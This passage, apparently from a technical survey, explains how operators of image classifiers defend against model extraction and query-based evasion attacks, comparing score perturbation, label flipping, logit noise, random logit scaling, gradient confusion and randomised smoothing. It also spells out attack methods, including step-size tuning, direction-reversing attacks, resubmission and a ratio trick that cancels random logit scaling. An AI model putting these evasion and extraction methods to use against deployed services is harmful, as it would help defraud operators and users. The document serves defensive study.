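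The defender first works out the value of each class, which is its entry in Gz. The solution is then to move a total probability of ε/2 from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest. Suppose the values for mole, melanoma, keratosis and other are 0.2, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, and ε is 0.30. The defence then moves 0.15 from melanoma to keratosis and returns (0.640, 0.138, 0.203, 0.019). The melanoma score falls by more than half. The label is still "mole", although no constraint guarantees this.

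Mazeika and colleagues got better results by using the same z for every query, because the pushes then add up instead of cancelling out. They also trained the stand-in on the attacker's own queries and assumed these all arrived in one batch. A real defender would have to update the stand-in as queries came in.

**ModelGuard**, by Tang and colleagues, adds the constraint that the top class must not change. The simpler of its two versions moves probability from classes with high true scores to classes with low ones. With ε = 0.30 it would return (0.490, 0.288, 0.053, 0.169) for the lesion. The other version is designed to leave an attacker who tries to recover the true scores as uncertain about them as possible. Tang and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier defences against such attackers.

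### The copy's accuracy against the defender's loss

Mazeika and colleagues compared the first four of these defences on CIFAR-10, against an attacker with suitable photographs. The table shows the copy's accuracy, which was 91.0% without any defence. In the first three columns of results, each defence was set to lower the defender's accuracy by 1, 2 or 5 percentage points. In the last two, the average total change to the scores was fixed instead.

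| Defence | 1 point lost | 2 points lost | 5 points lost | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in a random wrong class | 90.2% | 89.7% | 89.4% | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| Deceptive scores | – | – | – | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 89.6% | 88.1% | 83.7% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| Prediction poisoning | 87.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Gradient redirection | 83.6% | 78.5% | 76.6% | 89.9% | 84.5% |

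(The dashes mark settings where deceptive scores would have needed an average change of more than 1.0, which Mazeika and colleagues considered unusable.)

Gradient redirection looks good if the operator cares only about labels, since giving up one point of accuracy lowers the accuracy of the attacker's copy by more than seven. It looks much worse if users need the scores. An average change of 0.2 in the scores would be serious for a doctor relying on them, but it lowered the copy's accuracy by about one point at most under any of the defences.

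The ranking also depends on the task. On photographs of 200 bird species, adaptive misinformation hurt the copy more than gradient redirection did once the defender accepted a loss of 2 or 5 points.

### How attackers get around crafted scores

An attacker's easiest response is to ignore the scores and train only on the labels. Lee and colleagues tried this against their own defence on CIFAR-10. The copy reached 78% agreement after 19,200 queries, nearly as high as the 82% reached without any defence. With unaltered scores, an attacker needed only 4,800 queries to reach 78%, so the defence quadrupled the number of queries needed in this test.

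At best, then, a label-preserving defence protects the model as well as label-only output would. Its advantage is that users still receive scores, but the scores are less accurate.

Gradient redirection can change labels, so an attacker who ignores the scores doesn't avoid its effect completely. Mazeika and colleagues found that label-only copies began with more errors but lost less accuracy as the defence got stronger. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a paper on label-only copying, reports that its attack can evade both prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation. In the paper's results, the strongest setting of adaptive misinformation also reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 91.56% to 85.14%.

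Other attackers try to recover the true scores. If the attacker knows the defence, the best possible method, according to Tang and colleagues, is to average all the true vectors that could have produced the one returned. The attacker can look for these by running the defence on many made-up vectors and recording the results in a table. With the deceptive scores above, 0.207 could come from 0.019 or 0.097. If both were equally likely, the attacker would guess 0.058, which is wrong in either case but much closer to the true score than 0.207 is.

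A neural network can learn to undo the perturbation. Lee and colleagues trained a small one on 16,670 pairs of true and altered vectors. It recovered some of the lost information, but the copied model reached only 22% agreement. Later attackers did better. Ullah and Khojasteh point to D-DAE, a learned recovery attack that can reverse defences that are fixed functions of the input. This creates a dilemma for the defender, because fixing the change for each input is also the usual way to stop attackers from averaging out random noise.

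Attackers can average out fixed changes by varying the input slightly, as they can with fixed noise. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a "smoothing attack" by Lukas and colleagues that does this when copying a model.

### Flipping labels at a constant rate

An operator could also change the labels, for example by returning a wrong one 10% of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that flipping labels at a constant rate does not prevent extraction.

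In the two-feature model, for example, if the clinic draws fresh randomness for each answer, the attacker can repeat every query nine times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Finding the boundary then takes about 190 queries instead of 21. The number of repeats needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(½ − ρ)², where ρ is the flip rate. A flip rate of 40% would force the attacker to repeat each query more than 200 times, but it would also make the classifier almost useless to patients.

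If each input always gets the same label, flipped or not, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query but can still copy the model. About 90% of the labels in any neighbourhood of similar inputs are still right, so a network trained on enough of them will learn the correct pattern.

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested flipping 10% of the labels returned by models that classify items using their links to other items, such as users of a social network. Its attack, which needs only the returned labels, still produced better copies than the other attacks tested. The operator could flip labels more often near the decision boundary, where the attacker has to search, but in a medical classifier the extra errors would then fall on borderline patients.

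### Recovering a network's parameters from labels

Cryptographers have tried to recover the actual parameters of neural networks from labels alone. Most of this work concerns fully connected ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network behaves like a linear model and the boundary between two classes is flat. The boundary bends where a neuron switches on or off, and an attacker can find the bends from labels:

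1. Pick two inputs with different labels and search between them for a point on the boundary.
2. Follow the boundary until it bends.
3. Collect several bends caused by the same neuron. Together they show where that neuron switches, which gives its weights up to an unknown scale and sign.
4. Work out the sign, which determines the side on which the neuron is on. When the whole layer is known, start on the next one.

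*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack that could in theory recover an equivalent network from labels. The attack had to guess the signs, so its running time grew exponentially. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) then found a way to work out the signs. They claimed that the whole attack takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. They reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons.

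Carlini and colleagues left a full attack from queries alone to future work. When attacking each layer, they assumed they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They also used the model's internals to calculate the direction of the boundary, which a real attacker would have to estimate from many queries.

#### The problem of neurons that never switch

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, October 2025) challenged the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. The attack can only learn about a neuron by finding inputs that switch it, and some neurons are on for almost every input. If a neuron is off for one input in a million, only about two in a million pairs of random inputs fall on opposite sides of its switching point.

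Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on handwritten digits and on photographs of clothing. The rarest switches between a neuron's on and off states became exponentially less likely with depth, so the number of queries needed to recover the network could also grow exponentially. Leaving out a neuron that is always off does no harm, because its output is zero, but leaving out one that is always on spoils the rest of the recovery, because it affects every later layer.

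They also proposed a partial solution for neurons that are always on. Such a neuron just passes its weighted sum to the next layer, so the attacker can work out its combined effect from how neurons in that layer switch. This doesn't reveal the neuron's own weights, but the copy gives the same answers as long as the neuron stays on.

#### The first complete attacks

In September 2026, the same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, published a complete attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. It recovered four trained networks using only the labels they returned. Each network had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 14,000 parameters. The attack found every neuron except those that were off at least 99% of the time. On 100,000 inputs of random noise, the copies gave the same label as the originals between 98.5% and 100% of the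 time. These figures don't directly show how well the copies would do on real images.

A better method for finding the signs made this possible. The earlier method followed the boundary away from each bend and needed 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron. The new one compares the boundary's direction on either side of each bend already collected, so it needs no extra queries. In a separate test on a network with five layers of 128 neurons, it got 506 of 510 signs right from 50 bends per neuron, while the earlier method got 337. That test supplied exact values for everything else, so it doesn't show that a complete attack would work on a network of that size.

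The complete attacks took about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each network with six. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, attacking one of the shallower networks, which could be trained on a laptop, would cost about $2.7 million.

Ito and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons and can send any numbers as input, with very high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary photographs, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, would not allow such fine searches. Research on weaker assumptions has begun. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with image networks whose design the attacker doesn't know.

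### Higher costs and real barriers

Query counts are more useful when an operator compares them with the number an attacker can send. The attacker described earlier has three accounts and can send 300 queries a day.

| What the attacker wants | Answers available | Queries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic model | Scores | 41 | Less than a day |
| Two-class logistic model | Labels | 2,050 | 7 days |
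| Substitute for a CIFAR-10 classifier (78% agreement) | Scores | 4,800 | 16 days |
| Substitute for a CIFAR-10 classifier (78% agreement) | Labels | 19,200 | 64 days |
| Parameters of a network with 64 hidden neurons | Labels | 5.3 billion | Nearly 50,000 years |

An attacker can still copy a simple model or train a substitute when the scores are hidden, but it takes longer. The extra weeks may be useful if they give the operator time to notice the attack, or if the model will soon be out of date. Rounding the scores delays the attacker less than hiding them, and crafted perturbations delay the attacker at most about as much as returning only labels, unless they also change the labels. An operator whose users don't need scores should therefore return only labels and avoid the complications of crafted perturbations.

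Label-only output currently makes it hard to recover the parameters of a realistic neural network. This may not last, since the attacks went from theory to complete recoveries of small networks in two years. The protection also depends on limiting queries. If 24,000 fraudulent accounts, the number used in the campaign against Claude, each sent 100 queries a day, the last attack in the table would take about six years, but building the label-only substitute would take less than a day.

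An attacker who sees only labels can never learn the overall scale of a logistic model's parameters, or the individual weights of a neuron that is always on, however many queries they send. But they can reproduce the classifier's decisions without knowing either, so hiding this information protects very little of what makes the model worth copying.

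## Making it harder to find inputs that evade the classifier

An attacker can evade a classifier without copying it first, and often with far fewer queries. The CIFAR-10 substitute described earlier took 4,800 queries to reach 78% agreement. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026), Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier directly. The Square attack fooled it on 99.4% of the photographs, with an average of 112 queries per success.

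Most output defences against evasion distort the scores to mislead the attacker. The inputs that fool the classifier still exist, but they are harder to find.

### How small changes in the scores guide an attack

Suppose an attacker wants the lesion classifier to stop labelling a photograph "mole", perhaps to support a false insurance claim. The altered photograph must still look normal, so the attacker limits how much the pixel values change. A maximum-change limit of 0.05 lets each pixel value change by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels. A total-change limit restricts the square root of the summed squared changes, so a big change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

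The attacker watches the margin f(x), which is the top score minus the runner-up's. For the example lesion it is 0.640 − 0.288 = 0.352, and the label changes when it falls below zero. An attacker who had the model's internals could calculate which pixel changes lower the margin fastest. One who can only send queries has to estimate this. A common method is to pick a random direction u (a random amount of change for every pixel), move the photograph a small distance μ along it, and compute a finite difference:

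g = [(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ] · u

If μ is 0.01 and the margin drops from 0.352 to 0.349, the fraction is −0.3, so g points away from u. The attacker steps opposite to g, and so along u, the direction that lowered the margin. One random direction gives a very rough estimate for a photograph with thousands of pixels, so the attacker averages the estimates from many. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran an attack of this kind, called NES, with 30 directions per step on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

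Random search needs even less information, only the sign of f(x + μu) − f(x). The attacker tries a random change and keeps it if the difference is negative. Square works this way, changing a square patch at a random position each time. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that score-based attacks can halve a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy within 100 queries, even when each pixel can change by at most 8 brightness levels.

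### Why the size of the attacker's step matters

Both methods compare two scores that are almost equal, so a little noise can hide the difference. Suppose the operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.0 to each logit, and the attacker's change lowers the true logit margin between mole and melanoma by 0.01. The noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 2.0, so the attacker sees the correct sign 50.2% of the time, barely better than chance. If the change lowered the margin by 1.0, that would rise to 69%.

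Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed this for noise on the input. Their defence adds Gaussian noise of size ν to each photograph and runs the classifier once. For an attack that estimates directions, their limit on the number of queries grows with

(ν/μ + 0.71)²

If the noise is as large as the attacker's step, the upper limit on the number of queries the attack needs is about 6 times what it would be without noise. If the noise is ten times as large as the step, the limit is about 230 times higher than without noise. The attack may need fewer queries than this limit, but in the paper's experiments, attacks generally failed more often as the ratio of noise to step size (ν/μ) rose.

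An attacker who knows about the noise can take bigger steps. With ν and μ both at 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Steps that are too big make the estimates worse, and on ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. An attacker can search for the best step size in between. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, varied the patch size in Square against a CIFAR-10 classifier with input noise. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the classifier's accuracy under attack from 47.4% to 27.0%.

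Averaging repeated answers helps some attacks more than others. In Qin and colleagues' tests with 10,000 queries, asking about each input ten times cut Square's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%. It slightly raised the failure rate of NES on ImageNet, probably because the repeats used up queries that NES needed for further steps. Averaging also can't fully remove the effect of input noise, because a classifier's output isn't a linear function of its input. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* illustrates this with a function that adds up the squares of all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet photograph. For an all-zero input the true answer is 0, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 makes the average answer about 15, however many times the attacker asks.

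Qin and colleagues also let the attacker tune both the step and the number of repeats. The table shows the results for the Square attack on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 queries per photograph.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 11.6% |
| Input noise of 0.05, after training on noisy photographs | 92.4% | 37.8% |
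| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 49.9% |
| Adversarial training and input noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 73.0% |

Adversarial training means training the classifier on evasive inputs to make it harder to evade. It lowers accuracy and takes a lot of computing time, but an operator who can retrain gets much more protection from it than from noise alone.

### Noise on the logits

An operator who can't change the input can add the noise to the logits instead. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* measures such a defence by how often attacks succeed, how many queries they take, and how much they must distort the input. Distortion matters because an attack that succeeds only by visibly damaging the photograph may not fool a person looking at it.

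*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds noise only when the top score is below a threshold, because ordinary photographs rarely get low scores, whereas an attacker must pass through the low-confidence region near the boundary to change the label. The noise can also change the label there, so it hinders decision-based attacks too. However, an attack called SimBA withstood even large noise on these low-confidence answers. With a threshold of 0.7, the example lesion, which scores 0.640, would also get noise every time, even though the query is not an attack.

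The 2026 comparisons test a simpler version that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.0 to every logit, regardless of confidence. Their results for "boundary defence" are therefore for plain logit noise, and the original design might do better or worse.

### Making progress look like failure

AAA, the defence Chen and colleagues propose in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, is a crafted perturbation. It divides the logit margin into intervals, usually 6 wide, and reverses the trend inside each one. If c is the centre of the interval, the simplest version aims to display

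c − (true margin − c)

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True logit margin | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Displayed logit margin | 11.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

An attacker who reduces the true margin from 6.5 to 5.5 sees an enormous improvement. After that, every real step towards the boundary looks like a step back, so an attack that accepts only apparent improvements stalls just below 6. The defence is also designed to keep the top score close to a calibrated value, but it can't always do this and reach the target margin. The example lesion has a true margin of 0.8 and a target of 5.2, and with four classes a margin of 5.2 forces the mole score up to at least 0.98.

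Chen and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with Square, allowing 2,500 queries and changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The classifier kept 80.6% accuracy with AAA, compared with 67.4% for the best adversarially trained model.

The weakness of the simple version is that an attacker can reverse the rule and keep the changes that raise the displayed margin. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second version, in which the displayed margin follows a wave:

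true margin − 0.7τ · sin(2π(true margin − c)/τ)

τ is the width of each interval. The trend now reverses in only about two-fifths of each interval, so neither always lowering nor always raising the displayed margin works for an attacker.

Alternating between the two does work. In the Pendulum attack, from Dashtbani and colleagues, the attacker lowers the displayed margin until a set number of tries in a row bring no improvement, then raises it until that stalls too, and keeps alternating. This carries the attack over each hump in the wave. Against the wave version on CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries, ordinary Square succeeded on 45.8% of photographs and Pendulum on 81.4%. Pendulum averaged 2,946 queries per success, compared with 115 for Square. The attacker with three accounts and 300 queries a day would need about ten days for one photograph, so a query limit still helps.

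*Dashed Line Defense* describes a similar attack, which reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier protected by AAA from 61.7% to 41.5%. The paper's own defence divides each interval into narrow strips. In alternate strips the displayed margin rises with the true one, and in the others it falls. With the paper's example settings, true margins of 2.8, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4 appear as 4.36, 1.80, 3.24 and 2.28. An attacker can't tell which kind of strip the photograph is in, so neither a rise nor a fall in the displayed margin is a reliable guide for long. In the paper's ImageNet tests, this defence held up better than AAA against both ordinary and direction-reversing attacks.

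### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues published their own defence, random logit scaling, in July 2026. For each query, the service multiplies every logit by the same random number, usually between 0.5 and 10, before the softmax. This changes the scores a great deal but never changes the label, because multiplying by a positive number keeps the classes in the same order.

| Multiplier | Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis | Other |
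|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.288 | 0.053 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.315 | 0.134 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A useful change to the photograph might move the mole score by 0.003, which an attacker would never notice among swings of this size.

In tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier with up to 10,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 59.9% of 1,000 photographs, compared with 66.2% under plain logit noise and 100% with no defence. When the researchers repeated the test on all 10,000 test photographs, with the same range of multipliers, the attack succeeded on 69.3%. This 9.4-point difference is larger than the 6.3-point difference between the two defences, so small differences in such comparisons mean little.

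Multipliers of up to 1,000 protected the classifier better, reducing Square's success on the 1,000 photographs to 43.1%. But about 95% of these multipliers are above 50, and at 50 the lesion's mole score is already indistinguishable from 1. The service then returns little more than a label, with scores that give a false impression of certainty. An operator willing to accept this would do better to return only the label.

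Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who averages ten answers at each step. Square's success rose from 40.5% to 55.5% with multipliers up to 10, and from 56.5% to 69.9% with plain logit noise. Averaging may not be the best attack, however, because the same m multiplies every logit and an attacker can cancel it:

log(p_mole / p_melanoma) / log(p_mole / p_keratosis)

This ratio is 0.32 for the unaltered lesion scores and stays the same with a multiplier of 0.5 or 5. It reaches zero exactly when the melanoma score equals the mole score. An attacker could therefore track the ratio instead of the margin, using one query per try, as long as the service returns unrounded scores. Rounding to three decimals would make the ratio unusable at larger multipliers (keratosis shows as 0.000 at a multiplier of 5), but the attacker could wait for a small one.

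### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues' defence, gradient confusion, uses no randomness. It calculates how the true margin f responds to each pixel, then looks for altered scores whose own margin f̃ responds as differently as possible:

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩

subject to Σ |ỹ_i − y_i| ≤ 0.5

Here ∇f is the direction in which the true margin rises fastest, and ∇f̃ is the direction an attacker would infer from the altered scores ỹ. The product is most negative when the two point in opposite directions. If the solution changes the top class, a final correction restores the original one. The calculation adds about 15% to the running time. It also needs the model's internals, so an operator who only rents access to a classifier can't use it.

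The paper proves that misleading directions cause a random-search attacker to make wrong decisions. For very small steps, the probability of wrongly accepting or rejecting a change is at least the angle between the two directions divided by 180°. Over 100 steps of Square on ten photographs, the angle averaged about 27°, which gives a probability of at least 15%. Under AAA, the angle settled at 8° to 10°, which lowers the minimum probability to about 5%.

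The angle probably doesn't fully explain the protection. An attack heading 27° off course still makes 89% of the progress it would make heading straight at each small step, which would slow it down but not stop it. Yet most of the Square attacks failed, and those that succeeded needed only 11 queries on average, so the attack seems to have either worked almost at once or got stuck. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their angle measurements don't prove what causes the protection.

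### The defences compared

The October 2026 tests applied these defences to the same CIFAR-10 classifier and gave each attack 1,000 queries per photograph. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Square, maximum change | Square, total change | SignHunter | BruSLe | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 87.8% | 99.0% | 79.8% | – |
| Input noise | 80.5% | 24.9% | 66.5% | 82.9% | 1% |
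| Logit noise | 64.1% | 21.0% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 0.6% |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 12.8% | 21.1% | 51.8% | 0% |
| AAA, wave version | 43.4% | 9.8% | 32.1% | 66.8% | 0.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 4.2% | 14.5% | 38.6% | 0% |

(SignHunter estimates only whether each pixel should go up or down. BruSLe changes a small number of pixels as much as it likes.)

Gradient confusion did best against all four attacks, though not in every test. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the Square attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against gradient confusion and 26.7% against AAA. Gradient confusion also altered the scores most, which matters to anyone who bases a decision on them. The average total change on ImageNet was 0.58, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 for AAA and the two defences that randomise the logits.

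Many attackers can choose which photograph to use, so their overall chance of success can be higher than the 30.7% success rate for a single photograph. If the chances are independent, an attacker with five suitable photographs has an 84% chance of at least one success, using at most 5,000 queries.

The adaptive tests used the vision transformer. Pendulum raised the attack success rate against AAA from 26.7% to 40.5%. An attack that averaged ten answers succeeded 36.2% of the time against random logit scaling. Against gradient confusion, averaging succeeded 24.0% of the time and Pendulum 30.1%. Javeri and colleagues report the latter figure as the worst case for gradient confusion, and it is the lowest worst case of the three defences. But both adaptive attacks did worse against this defence than the standard Square attack, which had already reached 33.8%.

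That is not surprising, since neither attack targets gradient confusion. Averaging identical answers only wastes queries, and Pendulum exploits a wave that gradient confusion doesn't have. These results show that gradient confusion resists attacks designed for other defences, but they are little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who studies it.

### Attackers who see only labels

Label-preserving defences, including AAA, random logit scaling and gradient confusion, do nothing against decision-based attacks.

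A decision-based attacker usually starts with an image that the classifier already mislabels and moves it towards the original photograph, as HopSkipJump does when it measures a record's distance from the boundary. To evade the classifier, the attacker also tries other directions from the photograph, keeps any in which the boundary is closer, and stops when the difference between the mislabelled image and the photograph is too small to notice.

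*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker has to search close to the decision boundary because the label usually changes only there. The paper speeds up this search by using information from similar models that the attacker already has. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the top label from an online service.

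Nguyen and colleagues measured how accurate two CIFAR-10 classifiers remained under SignFlip, a decision-based attack.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, ResNet50 | Accuracy under attack, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.4% |
| AAA | 20.4% | 5.7% |
| Input noise | 85.5% | 86.0% |

AAA made no real difference. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that random logit scaling isn't effective against decision-based attacks, and *Dashed Line Defense* says its method neither helps nor harms.

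A defence that spoils the scores gives attackers a reason to switch to decision-based attacks. Chen and colleagues make the usual argument that attackers will rarely bother with these, because they take thousands of queries, compared with dozens for score-based attacks, and most services return scores. But attackers can feasibly make thousands of queries. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, the HopSkipJump attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on 86.4% of photographs within 2,000 queries, which would take the attacker with three accounts about a week. On ImageNet it succeeded 64.0% of the time with 5,000 queries and 99.6% with 20,000. Nguyen and colleagues found that RayS, another decision-based attack, did better than the score-based attacks they tried.

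As with copying, a label-preserving defence can therefore protect no better than label-only output does.

Input noise works better because it can change the label, and it does so mainly where the attacker is searching. In the small-noise study, noise of 0.01 changed the label of about 2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 19% of the images sent by the HopSkipJump attack. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate with 20,000 queries fell from 99.6% to 8.4%. An attacker can partly counter the noise by repeating each query and taking the majority label. With 20 repeats, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 22.7% to 46.6%, but the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 200,000, which would take nearly two years at 300 a day.

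With noise alone, an attack that combined queries with information from similar models succeeded every time. Adding adversarial training reduced its success rate to 42.4%.

### Sending the same input again

Noise that can change the label also gives attackers a new and very simple method, which is to send the same input until the classifier gets it wrong. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the classifier is right with probability p each time, and the noise is fresh, it is right N times in a row with probability

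p^N

Suppose a spam filter with random noise catches a certain email 95% of the time. A spammer can send the email 20 times without changing a word or seeing the filter's scores. The chance that the filter catches every copy is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one copy gets through is 64%.

A filter with fixed noise gives the same email the same result every time, so resending a blocked email doesn't help. If a filter with random noise catches each of 100 spam emails 95% of the time, about 5 get past it on the first try, and about 5 get past a fixed filter too. After 20 tries each, about 64 have got past the random filter at least once, but only the original 5 have got past the fixed one.

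The lesion example is worse because its margin is small. With the Laplace noise that changed its label in about 18% of answers, someone who sends the unaltered photograph five times has a 63% chance of seeing "melanoma" at least once.

How much this matters depends on how much an attacker gains from one mistake by the classifier. A single mistake may be enough to get a malicious email delivered or to unlock a door that uses face recognition. It helps the attacker less if a person reviews all the answers together, since four results of "mole" and one of "melanoma" would look odd. AAA, random logit scaling and gradient confusion avoid the problem because they never change the label.

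### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label, which makes the classifier itself harder to fool. If it labels nearly all the noisy copies of a photograph "mole", a small change to the photograph can't change enough of those labels to alter the result.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this into a guarantee in 2019. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change with a total size below

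R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, it is 0.25 × 1.645 = 0.41. The guarantee covers every possible attack within that distance, including attacks by someone who has the model.

The distance is short, however. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and a total change of 0.41 spread evenly over them moves each by about 2 brightness levels. The maximum-change attacks in the comparison table could move every value by almost 13 levels. A larger σ gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the noisier copies, so developers usually train it on noisy photographs. Certified methods already use heavy noise, with a σ of 0.25 or more, compared with 0.01 for the small-noise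 defence, which takes no vote and has no certificate.

Qin and colleagues object that smoothing requires running the classifier many times for each query, and that the averaging gives attackers a more accurate estimate of the direction in which to change their input. Smoothing does require this extra computation, but the second objection matters less if the service returns only the winning label.

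Smoothing is still random, so an attacker may succeed by resubmitting the same input. The service estimates p from a limited number of copies, and a different set of copies may give a different winning label. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test photograph and grouped them into votes of various sizes. Even with 100 copies per vote, the number used in the original work, accuracy fell below that of a fixed version as the attacker made more attempts.

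Using the same disturbances for every query stops an attacker from gaining anything by resubmitting, but it removes the certificate, because the proof requires a random sample of the possible disturbances. An attacker who knew the fixed set could look for a photograph that is misclassified under those disturbances. In the tests by Lucas and colleagues described earlier, however, this made little difference to smoothing.

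Fixing the noise did weaken another defence they tested, DiffPure, which adds noise to a photograph and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise but 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between three patterns restored the original accuracy, so DiffPure needed only a little variety in the noise.

An operator who wants to keep the certificate can use more noisy copies instead. Suppose there are two classes and 60% of noisy copies get the right label. A vote of 100 copies then picks the wrong label about 1.6% of the time, so an attacker who resubmits the input 20 times has a 28% chance of success. With 1,000 copies, the chance is negligible, but the service has to run the classifier 1,000 times for every answer. The service can also decline to answer when the vote is close, which for a medical classifier would mean sending the patient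 to a doctor.

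## Calculating what altered scores cost a decision

Random logit scaling and gradient confusion both lost 0% accuracy in the tests of evasion defences, but accuracy only measures how often the top-ranked class is right. A defence can change every score a doctor acts on without changing accuracy.

Suppose a clinic uses a two-class classifier to estimate each patient's risk of a serious disease, and gives an urgent scan to everyone at 10% or more. One patient's risk is 13%. The top class is "no disease", and it would still be "no disease" if the classifier reported 3% or 0.1%. Accuracy is the same in all three cases, but the patient gets the scan only if the classifier reports 13%.

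### What each defence does to one patient

**Rounding** to one decimal place gives this patient a reported risk of 10%, so the scan goes ahead. Everyone else between 5% and 15% gets the same figure, so rounding has in effect unintentionally lowered the clinic's threshold to 5%.

**Output noise** is easiest to follow in log-odds. A risk of 13% has log-odds of −1.901 and the 10% threshold has log-odds of −2.197, so the patient misses the scan if the noise is below −0.296. With Laplace noise of scale b, the probability of that is

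½ · e^(−0.296/b)

This is 2.6% at a scale of 0.1 and 28% at a scale of 0.5, with one noise draw on the log-odds. If the operator adds separate noise to each of the two logits, the log-odds contain two draws, and the figures rise to 6.4% and 36%.

**Random logit scaling** multiplies the log-odds by a random factor between 0.5 and 10 to hide the small score changes that guide an evasion attack. Any factor above 2.197/1.901 = 1.156 lowers the reported risk below 10%, and about 93% of factors are that large. With a factor of 5, the classifier reports a risk of about 0.007%.

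**Gradient confusion** depends on the model's internals, so its effect on this patient can't be worked out from the score alone. In the ImageNet tests in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, the total change to the scores was at least 0.07 for each of 1,000 photographs. In a two-class classifier, a total change of 0.07 moves each score by 0.035, which would be enough to turn 13% into 9.5%.

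### Why a garbled score is never worth more

A result by the statistician David Blackwell explains why alterations like rounding and noise can't improve the clinic's decisions. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared sources of information by how well people could decide with them. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by a fixed random process, without knowing anything more about the truth:

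Pr(r | θ) = Σ_s K(r | s) · Pr(s | θ)

Here θ is whether the patient has the disease, s is the true score and r is the released score. K(r | s) is the probability of releasing r when the true score is s. For rounding, K is always 0 or 1. With output noise, the same true score can produce many different released scores.

Blackwell proved that a garbled source is never more useful than the original, whatever the decision and however harmful each mistake is. A doctor who has the true score could round it or add noise to it, then follow whatever rule works best for altered scores. This doctor would do as well, on average, as one who saw only the altered score. The true score also allows other rules, so having it can't lead to worse decisions if the doctor uses it well.

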